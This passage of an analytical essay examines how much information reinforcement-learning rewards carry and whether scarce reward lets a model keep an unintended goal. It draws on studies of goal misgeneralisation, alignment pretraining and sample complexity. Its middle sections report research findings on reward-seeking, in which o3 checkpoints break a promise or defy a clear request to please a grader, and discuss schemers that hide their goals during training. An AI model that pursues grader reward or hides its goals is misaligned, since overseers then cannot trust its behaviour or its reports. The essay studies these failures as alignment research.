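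The model received many rewards for the one problem. Each step used 1,024 attempts at it, and the model's performance on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand steps, or over a million rewards. But those rewards contained very little information about the reward function. An attempt earned 1 if its answer was 12.8 and 0 otherwise. Before training, the model gave 12.8 in 6.3% of samples, so identifying it as the rewarded answer took log₂(1/0.063), or about 4 bits. After that, anyone who knew the answer could predict every reward by reading the attempt.

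Most of the improvement came from fixing the model's output, so the 4 bits did not double its mathematical ability. Before this training, the model often repeated itself or failed to present a final answer in the required form. When the researchers rewarded any answer that the scoring program could read, right or wrong, accuracy still rose to about 65%. When they trained with no reward, using only a term that encourages varied output, accuracy reached 63.4% after 20 steps. Rewarding the right answer raised accuracy about 7 percentage points above what the format reward achieved.

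That remaining improvement came from one problem but extended to many others, and it seems to draw on abilities the model already had. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution into the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its score on MATH500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised it to 79.2%.

The results depended heavily on the starting model and on whether it could reach the rewarded answer. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Two other problems almost never produced a reward for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one because its label was wrong and the other because it was too hard. Training on them raised accuracy by 18 and 9 points, while nearly all the other problems tested raised it by around 30 or more. Even these smaller gains probably came more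 from the training term that encourages varied output than from the rewards.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen maths problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A misaligned goal would need to spread this broadly too, but general habits of reasoning may do so more easily than a particular goal.

### How rare can the selected behaviour be?

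If reinforcement learning only made a model's common behaviours more consistent, the original model should match the trained one when given enough attempts. Zeng and colleagues tested this with Mistral-Small-24B on competition mathematics, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. The trained model stayed at least 13 percentage points ahead, even with 128 attempts per problem. Some of the solutions it learned to find must therefore have been very rare before training.

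The same model also began to check and revise its work. The share of its responses that contained such behaviour rose from nearly 0% to about 50%, based on labels from an AI model. Zeng and colleagues take these results as evidence that training improved the model's reasoning and did more than reorder its likely answers.

This counts against a narrow version of the selection view, on which rewards can only promote what a model already does fairly often, but it is compatible with the broader version. A behaviour that appears in one response in a thousand looks like "nearly 0%" on a chart, and picking it out takes only about 10 bits. The starting model still mattered a great deal, since the older Mistral-7B-v0.1 showed no noticeable growth in these behaviours. Zeng and colleagues also found that training failed when the problems were too hard for the model to solve by its own exploration.

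### What pretraining text does to unintended behaviour

The evidence so far concerns mathematics. For the selection view to explain misaligned goals, pretraining must also affect how likely unintended behaviour is. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, a little contamination in the fine-tuning examples was enough for reinforcement learning to amplify an exploit. Pretraining includes far more text from which a model might pick up such behaviour.

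Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They studied what they call the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a model draws on when it takes on a role such as an AI assistant. One model received ordinary web text, and another received web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs facing difficult choices. The AIs acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI had chosen as it did.

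The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. The misaligned action would serve many different goals, for example by helping an AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions tested whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

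| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 51% in the third row doesn't show a settled preference for misaligned actions. The extra documents also made no difference on questions outside the situations they covered. Filtering and the positive documents had much clearer effects, which also appeared on the second set of questions. Ordinary text about AI does seem to make misaligned choices more likely, but the study is better evidence that pretraining can instil a good inclination than that it can instil a bad one.

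The tendency towards aligned actions also persisted after further training. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about aligned AIs then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining.

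After this training, the model pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AIs was less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They also found that other ways of adding such documents did produce a lasting increase in misalignment. So a behaviour's probability after pretraining does not, on its own, determine how common it will be in the finished model.

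The timing of the relevant text in training may also matter. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, an earlier paper, used models of 124 million parameters and labelled sentences in the training data as good or bad according to an automatic score. After learning from both kinds, the models wrote text in the good style, which reduced their average score for offensive language from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Introducing the labels only for the last 10% of training worked less well. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding their documents during the last 10% of training captured most of the benefit. The studies differ in model size, method and what they measured, so they don't settle how early an inclination has to form.

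After pretraining, none of these experiments trained the model by reinforcement learning on a reward it could exploit. They show that text can change which options a model favours, but not that this change would make reinforcement learning produce a misaligned goal sooner. A model's choices between two written options also reveal less about its aims than its behaviour over a long task would.

### The limit may have moved to pretraining

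The main reply to the selection view is that it moves the shortage of information to pretraining instead of removing it. Rewards can carry few bits because pretraining has already supplied the rest of the goal's description, which took a great deal of data. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text to reduce misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the first set of questions. Measured by the change in the odds, that is only about 3 bits per choice. An ideal learner could get 3 bits about one choice from a handful of informative rewards, but the text changed thousands of choices at once, including many for which the researchers had written no documents.

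On this view, how fast a misaligned goal forms depends mainly on how familiar the goal is. Stories, essays and safety research describe AIs that seek power, resist shutdown or care only about their scores. A model trained on such text may need few bits to adopt one of these patterns, if the rewards favour it. A strange goal that no one has described could have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. Rewards would then have to supply about 1,000 bits. That is few for a large training run, but the model would never produce behaviour that reflects the goal, and so would never earn a reward for it.

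This makes the reply convincing for goals that have to appear all at once, but less so for goals that can develop in stages. Suppose a behaviour has two parts, each of which the model tries once in a thousand attempts. If only the combination earns a reward, the model will need about a million attempts to find it. If the first part alone earns a reward, the model can learn it after about a thousand attempts and is then likely to find the second after roughly a thousand more, plus the time training takes to make the first part habitual. In a long run of reinforcement learning, each round of training changes the starting point for the next, so a goal that was unlikely to emerge at the end of pretraining can become more likely later.

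## The view that scarce reward favours unintended goals over intended ones

If the tests are good, a coding assistant earns the same rewards whether it aims to write software that works or software that passes the tests. Rewards can favour one aim over the other only in episodes where the two aims earn different rewards. Such episodes may be rare, because developers choose tests that they expect only working software to pass.

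Training rewards rule out goals that lead to failure in training, but they can't distinguish between goals that lead to equal reward. The model's earlier inclinations determine which of those goals it learns. Few of them are what the developers wanted, so people who hold this view expect the model to learn an unintended one.

### Telling two goals apart

Suppose an ideal learner is working out which of two goals its developers are rewarding. Before training, it considers a proxy goal 1,024 times as likely as the intended goal, which gives the proxy a lead of 10 bits. The two goals call for different behaviour in one episode in 1,000. In those episodes, the reward follows the intended goal 90% of the time and is wrong the other 10%.

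A correct reward in a telling episode is nine times as probable if the developers are rewarding the intended goal as it is if they are rewarding the proxy. It therefore moves the odds by log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, towards the intended goal. A wrong reward moves them back by the same amount, so the average gain is:

0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 ≈ 2.5 bits

About four telling episodes cancel the proxy's lead, and that many occur in about 4,000 episodes. The learner then assigns the two goals equal probability. Reaching 99% probability for the intended goal takes about 6,600 episodes.

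Pass/fail rewards for 4,000 episodes could carry up to 4,000 bits, but only about 10 of them bear on the choice between these goals. If five independent graders scored each episode, an episode that helps distinguish the goals would provide about 12.7 bits on average, so one such episode would usually be about enough to choose between them. Adding more graders would then help little, because the learner would still have to wait for such an episode.

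| Change to the example | Episodes needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| None | About 4,000 |
| Five independent graders score each episode | About 1,000 |
| Telling episodes are ten times as common | About 400 |
| The goals never differ in training | No number is enough |
| The reward usually pays the proxy when they differ | The proxy's lead keeps growing |

In the last case, more information increases the proxy's lead. If one episode in 1,000 is telling and the reward follows the proxy in 90% of those, then after 4,000 episodes the lead has grown from 10 bits to 20, or odds of about a million to one. Such a reward can still look very accurate, because it could be right in 99.9% of all episodes and wrong in every telling one.

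*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term "goal misspecification" for cases where the reward is wrong. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a goal that looks right in training but turns out to be wrong afterwards, which can happen even if every reward is correct. Both can happen in the same model.

Real training would probably need many more episodes than the ideal learner. Suppose a model acts on the intended goal in one attempt in 1,000, and GRPO samples 64 attempts at a task where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. In about 94% of such groups, every attempt follows the proxy. If the reward is accurate, all 64 attempts in these groups fail and GRPO learns nothing from them. The ideal learner would have treated those failures as strong evidence against the proxy.

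### How often the coin has to move

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still played competently but generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

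An agent running right sometimes hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could exist only because the first agent was better at staying alive.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. Training lasted 200 million steps and an episode could last at most 1,000, so there were at least 200,000 episodes, of which roughly 4,000 or more had a randomly placed coin. Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares, so their experiment does not show how many of these episodes the agent needed. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also found that more varied training fixed the CoinRun agent.

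Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried smaller shares and proved a theorem about why a few telling levels may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a share α of training levels are telling, and training may stop once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. An agent that always pursues the proxy scores perfectly on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each telling level, so its average shortfall is at most α. If α is at most ε, training can stop with the wrong goal in place. The theorem doesn't show that this outcome is likely, only that it is possible, because it makes no assumption about which near-perfect policy training will find.

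In the experiments, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy goal when few levels distinguished it from the intended one. In two of three maze games, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough, and training for much longer made the agents only slightly more robust.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then used algorithms that look for levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent pursuing the proxy does badly on telling levels, so the algorithms tend to select those. The most capable version prevented most misgeneralisation in all three games at every non-zero share of telling levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. They didn't change how they scored each episode, so this is good evidence that a shortage of telling episodes can be the limiting factor even when bandwidth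 is not.

That version had an unusual advantage because it calculated the best possible score by solving each maze. When the same algorithm had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. Finding revealing episodes can therefore require knowing what success looks like, which is harder for open-ended work than for a maze. Developers can ask people to judge difficult cases, but careful human labels are in limited supply.

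### Why a proxy might start ahead

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal because it depends on simpler features or because it gives the agent something to pursue more often. In one of their games, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were nearly always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless.

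Scarce reward may directly favour an unintended goal because an agent reaches intermediate steps more often than final success, and may come to value the steps themselves. Langosco and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, but did not test it by varying how often rewards arrived.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned the wrong priority even though its rewards contained the necessary information. The agent earned rewards for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields for protection, but these earned no reward. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

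Researchers set out to produce misgeneralisation in most of these examples, so the examples are weak evidence about how often it happens, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

### From coins to graders

Language models can misgeneralise in similar ways. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first". No reinforcement learning was involved, so underdetermination is not specific to rewards.

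InstructGPT is a second, less clear case. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions, where being informative was always right. However, OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so the rewards may have favoured answers like this one.

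*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic test. A model that does what its users want and a model that does what its grader rewards can behave identically in training, so the researchers created cases where the two would behave differently. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one style of code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the copies tend to follow their respective graders' preferences, the model is sensitive to what it thinks earns reward.

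The researchers applied this test to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew over the run, while preferences between other authorities stayed fairly flat and close to zero. Beliefs about the grader also affected more than coding style. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. What the model believed the grader rewarded had much more influence on whether it kept the promise at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

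The researchers checked the measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards. On one coding feature, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for this version and 33 for the original model.

The o3 result is the closest of these to a misaligned goal in a modern language model, because a preference for what the grader rewards can affect many kinds of task. But it doesn't show that a shortage of information caused the change. The rewards may have failed to distinguish pleasing the grader from serving the user, or they may have reinforced pleasing the grader when the two conflicted. More information in the rewards wouldn't fix the first problem if both goals always led to the same behaviour in training, and it could make the second worse.

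### Correcting beliefs and correcting values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training corrects a model's false beliefs more reliably than its wrong values. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, and the resulting errors push the model towards the truth, but a model can have the wrong values without making bad predictions. There is also no limit to the number of self-consistent values it could have.

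In CoinRun, for example, an agent that misjudges a jump is likely to die on almost any level, but an agent that aims for the end of the level instead of the coin loses no reward as long as the coin is there. Training therefore gives the agent far more information about how to jump than about which goal to pursue. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) points out that if an agent plans with a biased model of what is rewarding, improving its model of the world makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

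The asymmetry between beliefs and values is less fundamental than it sounds, because training affects both only through what the model does. A false belief can persist indefinitely if it never reduces reward. If a wrong value regularly does, training pushes against it as it would against a false belief. For example, the agent's goal changed when the coin moved in 2% of levels. How much better training corrects beliefs than values therefore depends on how often each kind of mistake affects reward. Mistakes about the world probably affect reward more often for models that answer factual questions, write code and use tools, but this depends on the training tasks and would need measuring.

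*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises a broader thesis of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, that AIs trained by something like current methods would have preferences very different from human ones. It objects that they rely on metaphor and offer no theory that data could refute. It is fair to demand such a theory for the broad thesis. The narrower claim about telling episodes can be tested, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version of it.

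### Why observing more behaviour may not help

There is a kind of underdetermination that even unlimited data cannot resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who wants to infer a person's preferences from what the person does. They represent the preferences as a reward function R and the person's way of acting on them, including any biases, as a planner p. Together these produce the person's policy π:

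p(R) = π

An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still cannot recover the reward function R without further assumptions, because for every R there is some planner that produces π. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket every week might want money and misjudge the odds. They might also want exactly to buy those tickets and be perfectly rational, want the opposite and always choose the worst action, or want nothing and act this way regardless.

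Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the odd ones. The odd explanations take barely more space to describe than the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of the person's desires and biases takes more. Reversing the signs of both the preferences and the planner also gives an equally good fit at almost the same complexity. Part of this argument is informal, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one.

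This result matters when developers build a reward from human choices or try to infer a model's goals from its behaviour. Both tasks require assumptions about what people value or how they reason that observation alone cannot supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The result does not apply directly to a model trained on a fixed reward, because that model can earn the reward without inferring anybody's preferences.

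People can understand each other's preferences, and they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share the assumptions needed to infer preferences from behaviour. Human writing is full of such judgements, so a pretrained model may have learned these assumptions too. The theorem rules out recovering preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, but a language model starts with much more.

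### Does the number of possible goals matter?

Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), argue that even if most goals that fit the rewards are unintended, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce an unintended goal. Like Turner, they point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. They also cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks often had parameter values close to those of networks that generalised, yet ordinary training reliably avoided them. Training is clearly much more likely to find some solutions than others that fit the data equally well.

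The result of a count also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with a random straight line drawn across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks random endpoints, a random point along a radius or a random midpoint. Goals have no agreed units for counting either. According to the post, counting still provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how training works.

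These are good objections to treating every goal as equally likely. They are weaker evidence that training finds the intended goal, because a network can generalise well to new examples of a familiar kind and still have the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, could play levels it had never seen. Belrose and Pope do cite research in which training performance predicted performance on fairly different test data, but the informative cases are those where a network can perform well in training and still fail.

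They go further and deny that an AI has a true goal underneath its behaviour. In their view, talk of goals just describes patterns in what a system does. Even if they are right, the problem remains, because one can describe the CoinRun agent's mistake entirely in terms of where it runs.

Critics in the discussion below the essay defend a corrected version of the counting argument that gives more weight to simpler goals, partly because more settings of a network's parameters produce simple behaviour. This version predicts that networks generalise, and they think it still gives most of the weight to unintended goals. Another participant replied that countless strange rules would fit the CoinRun levels with a moved coin, but the agent learned the straightforward one.

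The critics' best reply is that a schemer behaves well in training whatever its goal. No episode would then distinguish its goal from the intended one, moving the coin would reveal nothing, and no amount of information in the rewards would help. But this applies only once a model has a long-term goal and the ability to hide it. Until then, differences between its goal and the intended one can still reduce its reward.

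Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AIs will spontaneously become schemers at around 0.1% or less. Their objections to counting arguments can't support so low a number on their own, because refuting an argument for high odds doesn't show that the odds are low. They also give brief reasons why scheming might be hard for networks to learn, but these are much less developed than their case against counting arguments.

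### What each side has to assume about the prior

Pretraining may also have given a language model a good understanding of the intended goal, since instructions, promises and ordinary standards of honesty appear throughout human writing. The intended goal could then start with the 10-bit lead that the worked example gave to the proxy, and scarce reward would help preserve that lead. Even if flawed rewards favoured the proxy in 90% of the episodes that distinguish the two goals, an ideal learner would need about 4,000 episodes in all to lose its preference for the intended goal.

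| | Telling rewards favour the intended goal | Telling rewards favour the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior favours the intended goal | The intended goal starts ahead and gains | Scarcity protects the intended goal |
| Prior favours the proxy | Scarcity protects the proxy | The proxy starts ahead and gains |

Scarce reward information leaves the model's existing inclinations in place. It favours unintended goals only if the model was already more inclined towards them than towards the intended ones, so defending the third view requires an independent reason to believe that the model had this inclination.

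Scarce reward can favour unintended goals even without an equal prior over all goals, as long as the unintended goals that fit the rewards are together more probable than the intended one. If there are 1,000 of them and each is 1% as likely as the intended goal, together they are ten times as likely. A single informative episode can, however, count against hundreds of them at once. Optimists have to assume that the intended goal is more probable than all the remaining unintended goals combined, including very natural ones such as pleasing the grader.

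Understanding the intended goal isn't enough to meet that condition. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a late checkpoint received a request for a random odd number, along with apparently stray text about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Although the request was very clear, another aim had more influence on the answer. However, Tice and colleagues' experiments suggest that pretraining can make good choices much more likely before the model receives any rewards.

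The prior may also be more orderly than counting arguments imply. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then gave them choices between pairs of objects. Training did not determine how they should choose. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a simple score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. But colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A network's preferences among goals can therefore be consistent and still depend on the details of its training.

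Brown and Young also found that goals learned in a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different target. When the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new. Reversing the order of the stages could substantially change the agents' final goals. The second-stage rewards were accurate, but they did little to remove preferences that no longer affected the agents' scores. If language models behave similarly, a goal that forms early, whether intended or not, could persist through later training with better rewards.

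## What sample-complexity theory shows about the number of episodes needed

The calculations so far have mostly assumed an ideal learner choosing between particular goals, while sample-complexity theory covers whole classes of learners and problems. Sample complexity is the number of samples, such as episodes, that a learner needs to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, with a chance of failure of at most δ.

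An upper bound shows that some algorithm can solve every problem in a class with at most a certain number of samples. A lower bound shows that any algorithm needs at least a certain number of samples to solve the hardest problems in the class for that algorithm. It may need far fewer on most of the others, so a lower bound of a million episodes does not mean a given model will take a million episodes to learn a given behaviour.

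### The counting bound

Suppose the reward could favour any of M goals, all equally likely, and each episode reveals at most C bits about which one. Identifying the favoured goal takes log₂ M bits, so the learner needs about log₂(M)/C episodes. With 2²⁰ goals (about a million), the learner needs about 20 episodes at one bit each, or 2,000 at 0.01 bits each.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this exact by allowing for mistakes. If the learner names the wrong goal with probability at most e, the number of episodes n must satisfy

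n ≥ ((1 − e) × log₂ M − 1) / C

If each episode provides one bit, identifying one of 2²⁰ equally likely goals with a 10% chance of error takes at least 17 episodes. No learning algorithm can do it in fewer, even if it uses earlier results to choose each attempt. Fewer bits may be needed if some goals are more likely than others at the start, as in the argument that pretraining supplies the goal.

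Real learners usually need more episodes because they don't extract all the information in a reward. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) counts the extra calls to the answer-checking program that result from a similar gap between the information a learner receives and the information it can use.

### A minimax bound, term by term

A learner that knows which goal earns reward may still not know how to achieve it. Theorists study both problems together in small decision problems, where a learner moves between a limited number of states and has a limited number of actions in each. A minimax bound gives the number of samples that the best algorithm needs on the problem that is hardest for it. For small problems with discounted rewards, *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves that this number, up to a constant factor, is

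S × A × (1/(1−γ))³ × (1/ε²) × log(SA/δ)

The bound includes the number of states S times the number of actions A because the learner may have to try every action in every state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Doubling that number multiplies the number of samples needed by eight. Halving the margin ε multiplies it by four, because smaller differences are harder to distinguish from chance variation. The logarithm accounts for the risk of unrepresentative samples and grows slowly.

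The formula gives 3.6 million samples, times the unknown constant, for a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, about 10 steps that matter, a margin of 1 out of a possible total of 10, and a 5% chance of failure. Each sample is a single step. Cutting the chance of failure to 0.5% increases the number of samples by only about a quarter.

In these bounds, the number of episodes needed depends on the size of the problem, its length and the precision required. None of these terms measures how many bits a reward can carry.

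The formula is no use for predicting how a language model learns, because the model's state is the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. Models learn anyway because what they learn from one text carries over to others. They also don't have to learn what state each action leads to, as is necessary in many small problems, because adding a token to a text always gives a predictable result.

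### Finding reward and reading it

A lock that opens only after the right sequence of 20 two-way choices has 1,048,576 possible sequences, so random guessing takes about a million tries on average. The counting bound, at one bit per try, is only 20 tries.

The gap arises because success is rare. The first random try at the lock yields about 0.00002 bits of information on average, and at that rate collecting 20 bits takes about a million tries. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) notes that when only one action earns any reward, an agent "cannot do better than trying every action".

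Now suppose a model makes each choice correctly 90% of the time. It opens the lock on 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its attempts, so it needs about 8 attempts on average to open it once. The lock and the pass/fail reward are the same, but the model succeeds more than 100,000 times as fast.

Changing the feedback can also help:

| Learner and feedback | Attempts needed to learn the combination |
|---|---|
| Random guessing, pass/fail | About 1,000,000 on average |
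| Right 90% of the time at each step, pass/fail | About 8 on average |
| No prior knowledge, number of correct choices shown at the end | At most 21 |
| No prior knowledge, every choice marked right or wrong | 1 |

In the third row, the learner can make one attempt and then change one choice at a time. The final count carries at most 4.4 bits per attempt, only about four times the maximum for pass/fail. The learner needs far fewer attempts because the count rewards partial progress, which lets it improve before it has ever opened the lock.

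A model's chance of earning a reward also depends on how many tokens it can write per attempt. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) models the number of tokens a starting model writes before it first reaches a correct solution. An attempt succeeds if this number is within the token budget. Suppose the number follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20,000. A budget of 1,000 tokens then gives a pass rate of 5%, while a budget of 10,000 gives 39%. The larger budget raises the average information in a pass/fail reward from 0.28 bits to 0.97 under the same scoring rule.

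### What the starting model has to cover

The 90% model opens the lock quickly because it already gives the right answer a reasonable probability, a property called good coverage. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures this with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability the best policy gives a response and the probability the starting model gives it. Lower values mean better coverage. For a policy that always opens the lock, the coefficient is about a million if the starting model guesses at random and about 8 if it is right 90% of the time at each step.

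The theory separates the number of responses the model must write from the number that need a score. Widely used methods such as online DPO sample responses from the current model and score them. Earlier work showed that even the number of scores online DPO needs can grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient. GRPO also relies on the current model to produce successes by chance, so it should face much the same difficulty.

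More deliberate exploration can make the number of scores independent of coverage. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, samples many pairs of responses from the starting model. In its first phase, it requests scores only for pairs that differ in ways the pairs already scored do not. This relies on the assumption that reward differences depend linearly on a limited number of features, so scores for poor responses also help predict the reward for good ones that the model has not yet written.

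The number of responses the model must generate is harder to reduce. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with one good response that the starting model rarely produces. Any algorithm that obtains responses by sampling must draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a limit, unless it scores at least an eighth of all possible responses. Giving each response a more detailed score does not remove this requirement.

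The limit exists because the theory assumes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the largest reward is 1 and the penalty has weight β, the best policy can make a response at most e^(1/β) times as probable as it was under the starting model. At β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the model starts by guessing at random, the best policy would then open the lock only about 2% of the time. A strong enough penalty can therefore keep a very rare behaviour rare even after the model finds it, whether or not the developers want that behaviour.

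These theorems apply to a simplified model, equivalent to training only the last layer of a network, and assume this layer can represent the best policy. Under stronger assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm that can restart from partial responses needs to cover only each next token, not the whole sequence. For the random guesser, that would reduce the coefficient from about a million to 2. But the result requires a small set of known features that describe the best choice at every step, which the plain pass/fail lock lacks.

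### Scores for outcomes and scores for steps

If a reward arrives only at the end of a long attempt, it seems obvious that the learner will need many more episodes than if someone had marked every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the difference can be surprisingly small. They consider a fixed set of recorded attempts in which the learner sees only each attempt's total reward, and they assume that this total is the sum of hidden rewards for individual steps. By fitting a reward function to the totals, the learner can estimate the step rewards and then use any method designed for step-by-step feedback. To estimate a policy's value within a margin ε, this takes a number of attempts that grows at most in proportion to

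H³ × C × log(|R|/δ) / ε²

H is the number of steps, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C here measures coverage, not bits per episode. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the policy of interest takes an action in a state to how often the recorded attempts do. The logarithm of |R| is the information needed to pick out one candidate, as in the counting bound.

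Jia and colleagues show that, at states the recorded attempts visit frequently, a large overestimate at one step can't often cancel a large underestimate at another and leave the total looking right. Different attempts reach such a state by different routes and continue in different ways, so large errors before or after it would show up as variation in the totals.

The third and fourth rows of the lock table show the same pattern on a small scale. Seeing only the final count instead of a mark for every choice raises the number of attempts needed from 1 to at most 21, which is still far below a million.

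The theorem is less reassuring for language models. Jia and colleagues point out in discussing DPO that when every token is a step, the final state contains the whole text, so covering the states means covering entire responses. The required number of attempts can then grow exponentially with length. The factor H³ alone is large, at 125,000 for a 50-step argument and a trillion for a 10,000-token response. The theorem shows that late rewards are not always a severe handicap, but not that they are harmless in long reasoning or agent tasks.

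Jia and colleagues also prove that developers can, in principle, construct step-by-step rewards from final outcomes. The advantage of each step, meaning how much it changes the expected final reward, is a valid step reward. Developers can estimate it by restarting the model from intermediate points and measuring how often it succeeds. This gives the learner much denser feedback, but if the final test is flawed, the step rewards will have the same flaw.

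### Learning from comparisons

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that a learner given comparisons instead of numerical rewards can manage with the same number of episodes. This holds even though comparisons seem to contain less information, since anyone who knows two rewards can tell which is higher, but knowing which is higher doesn't reveal the rewards. Their method keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far and requests new comparisons only when those functions differ on an episode. The number of comparisons therefore depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how many episodes the learner runs.

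The method may still need many more human judgements than episodes. For small decision problems, it needs up to about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons, leaving out logarithms and constants. With 100 states (S), 4 actions (A), 10 steps (H) and a margin (ε) of 1, the bounds are about 400,000 episodes and at least 256 million comparisons under a standard model of human choice, where α is at most 1/4. These are guarantees for one method, and other methods may need far fewer.

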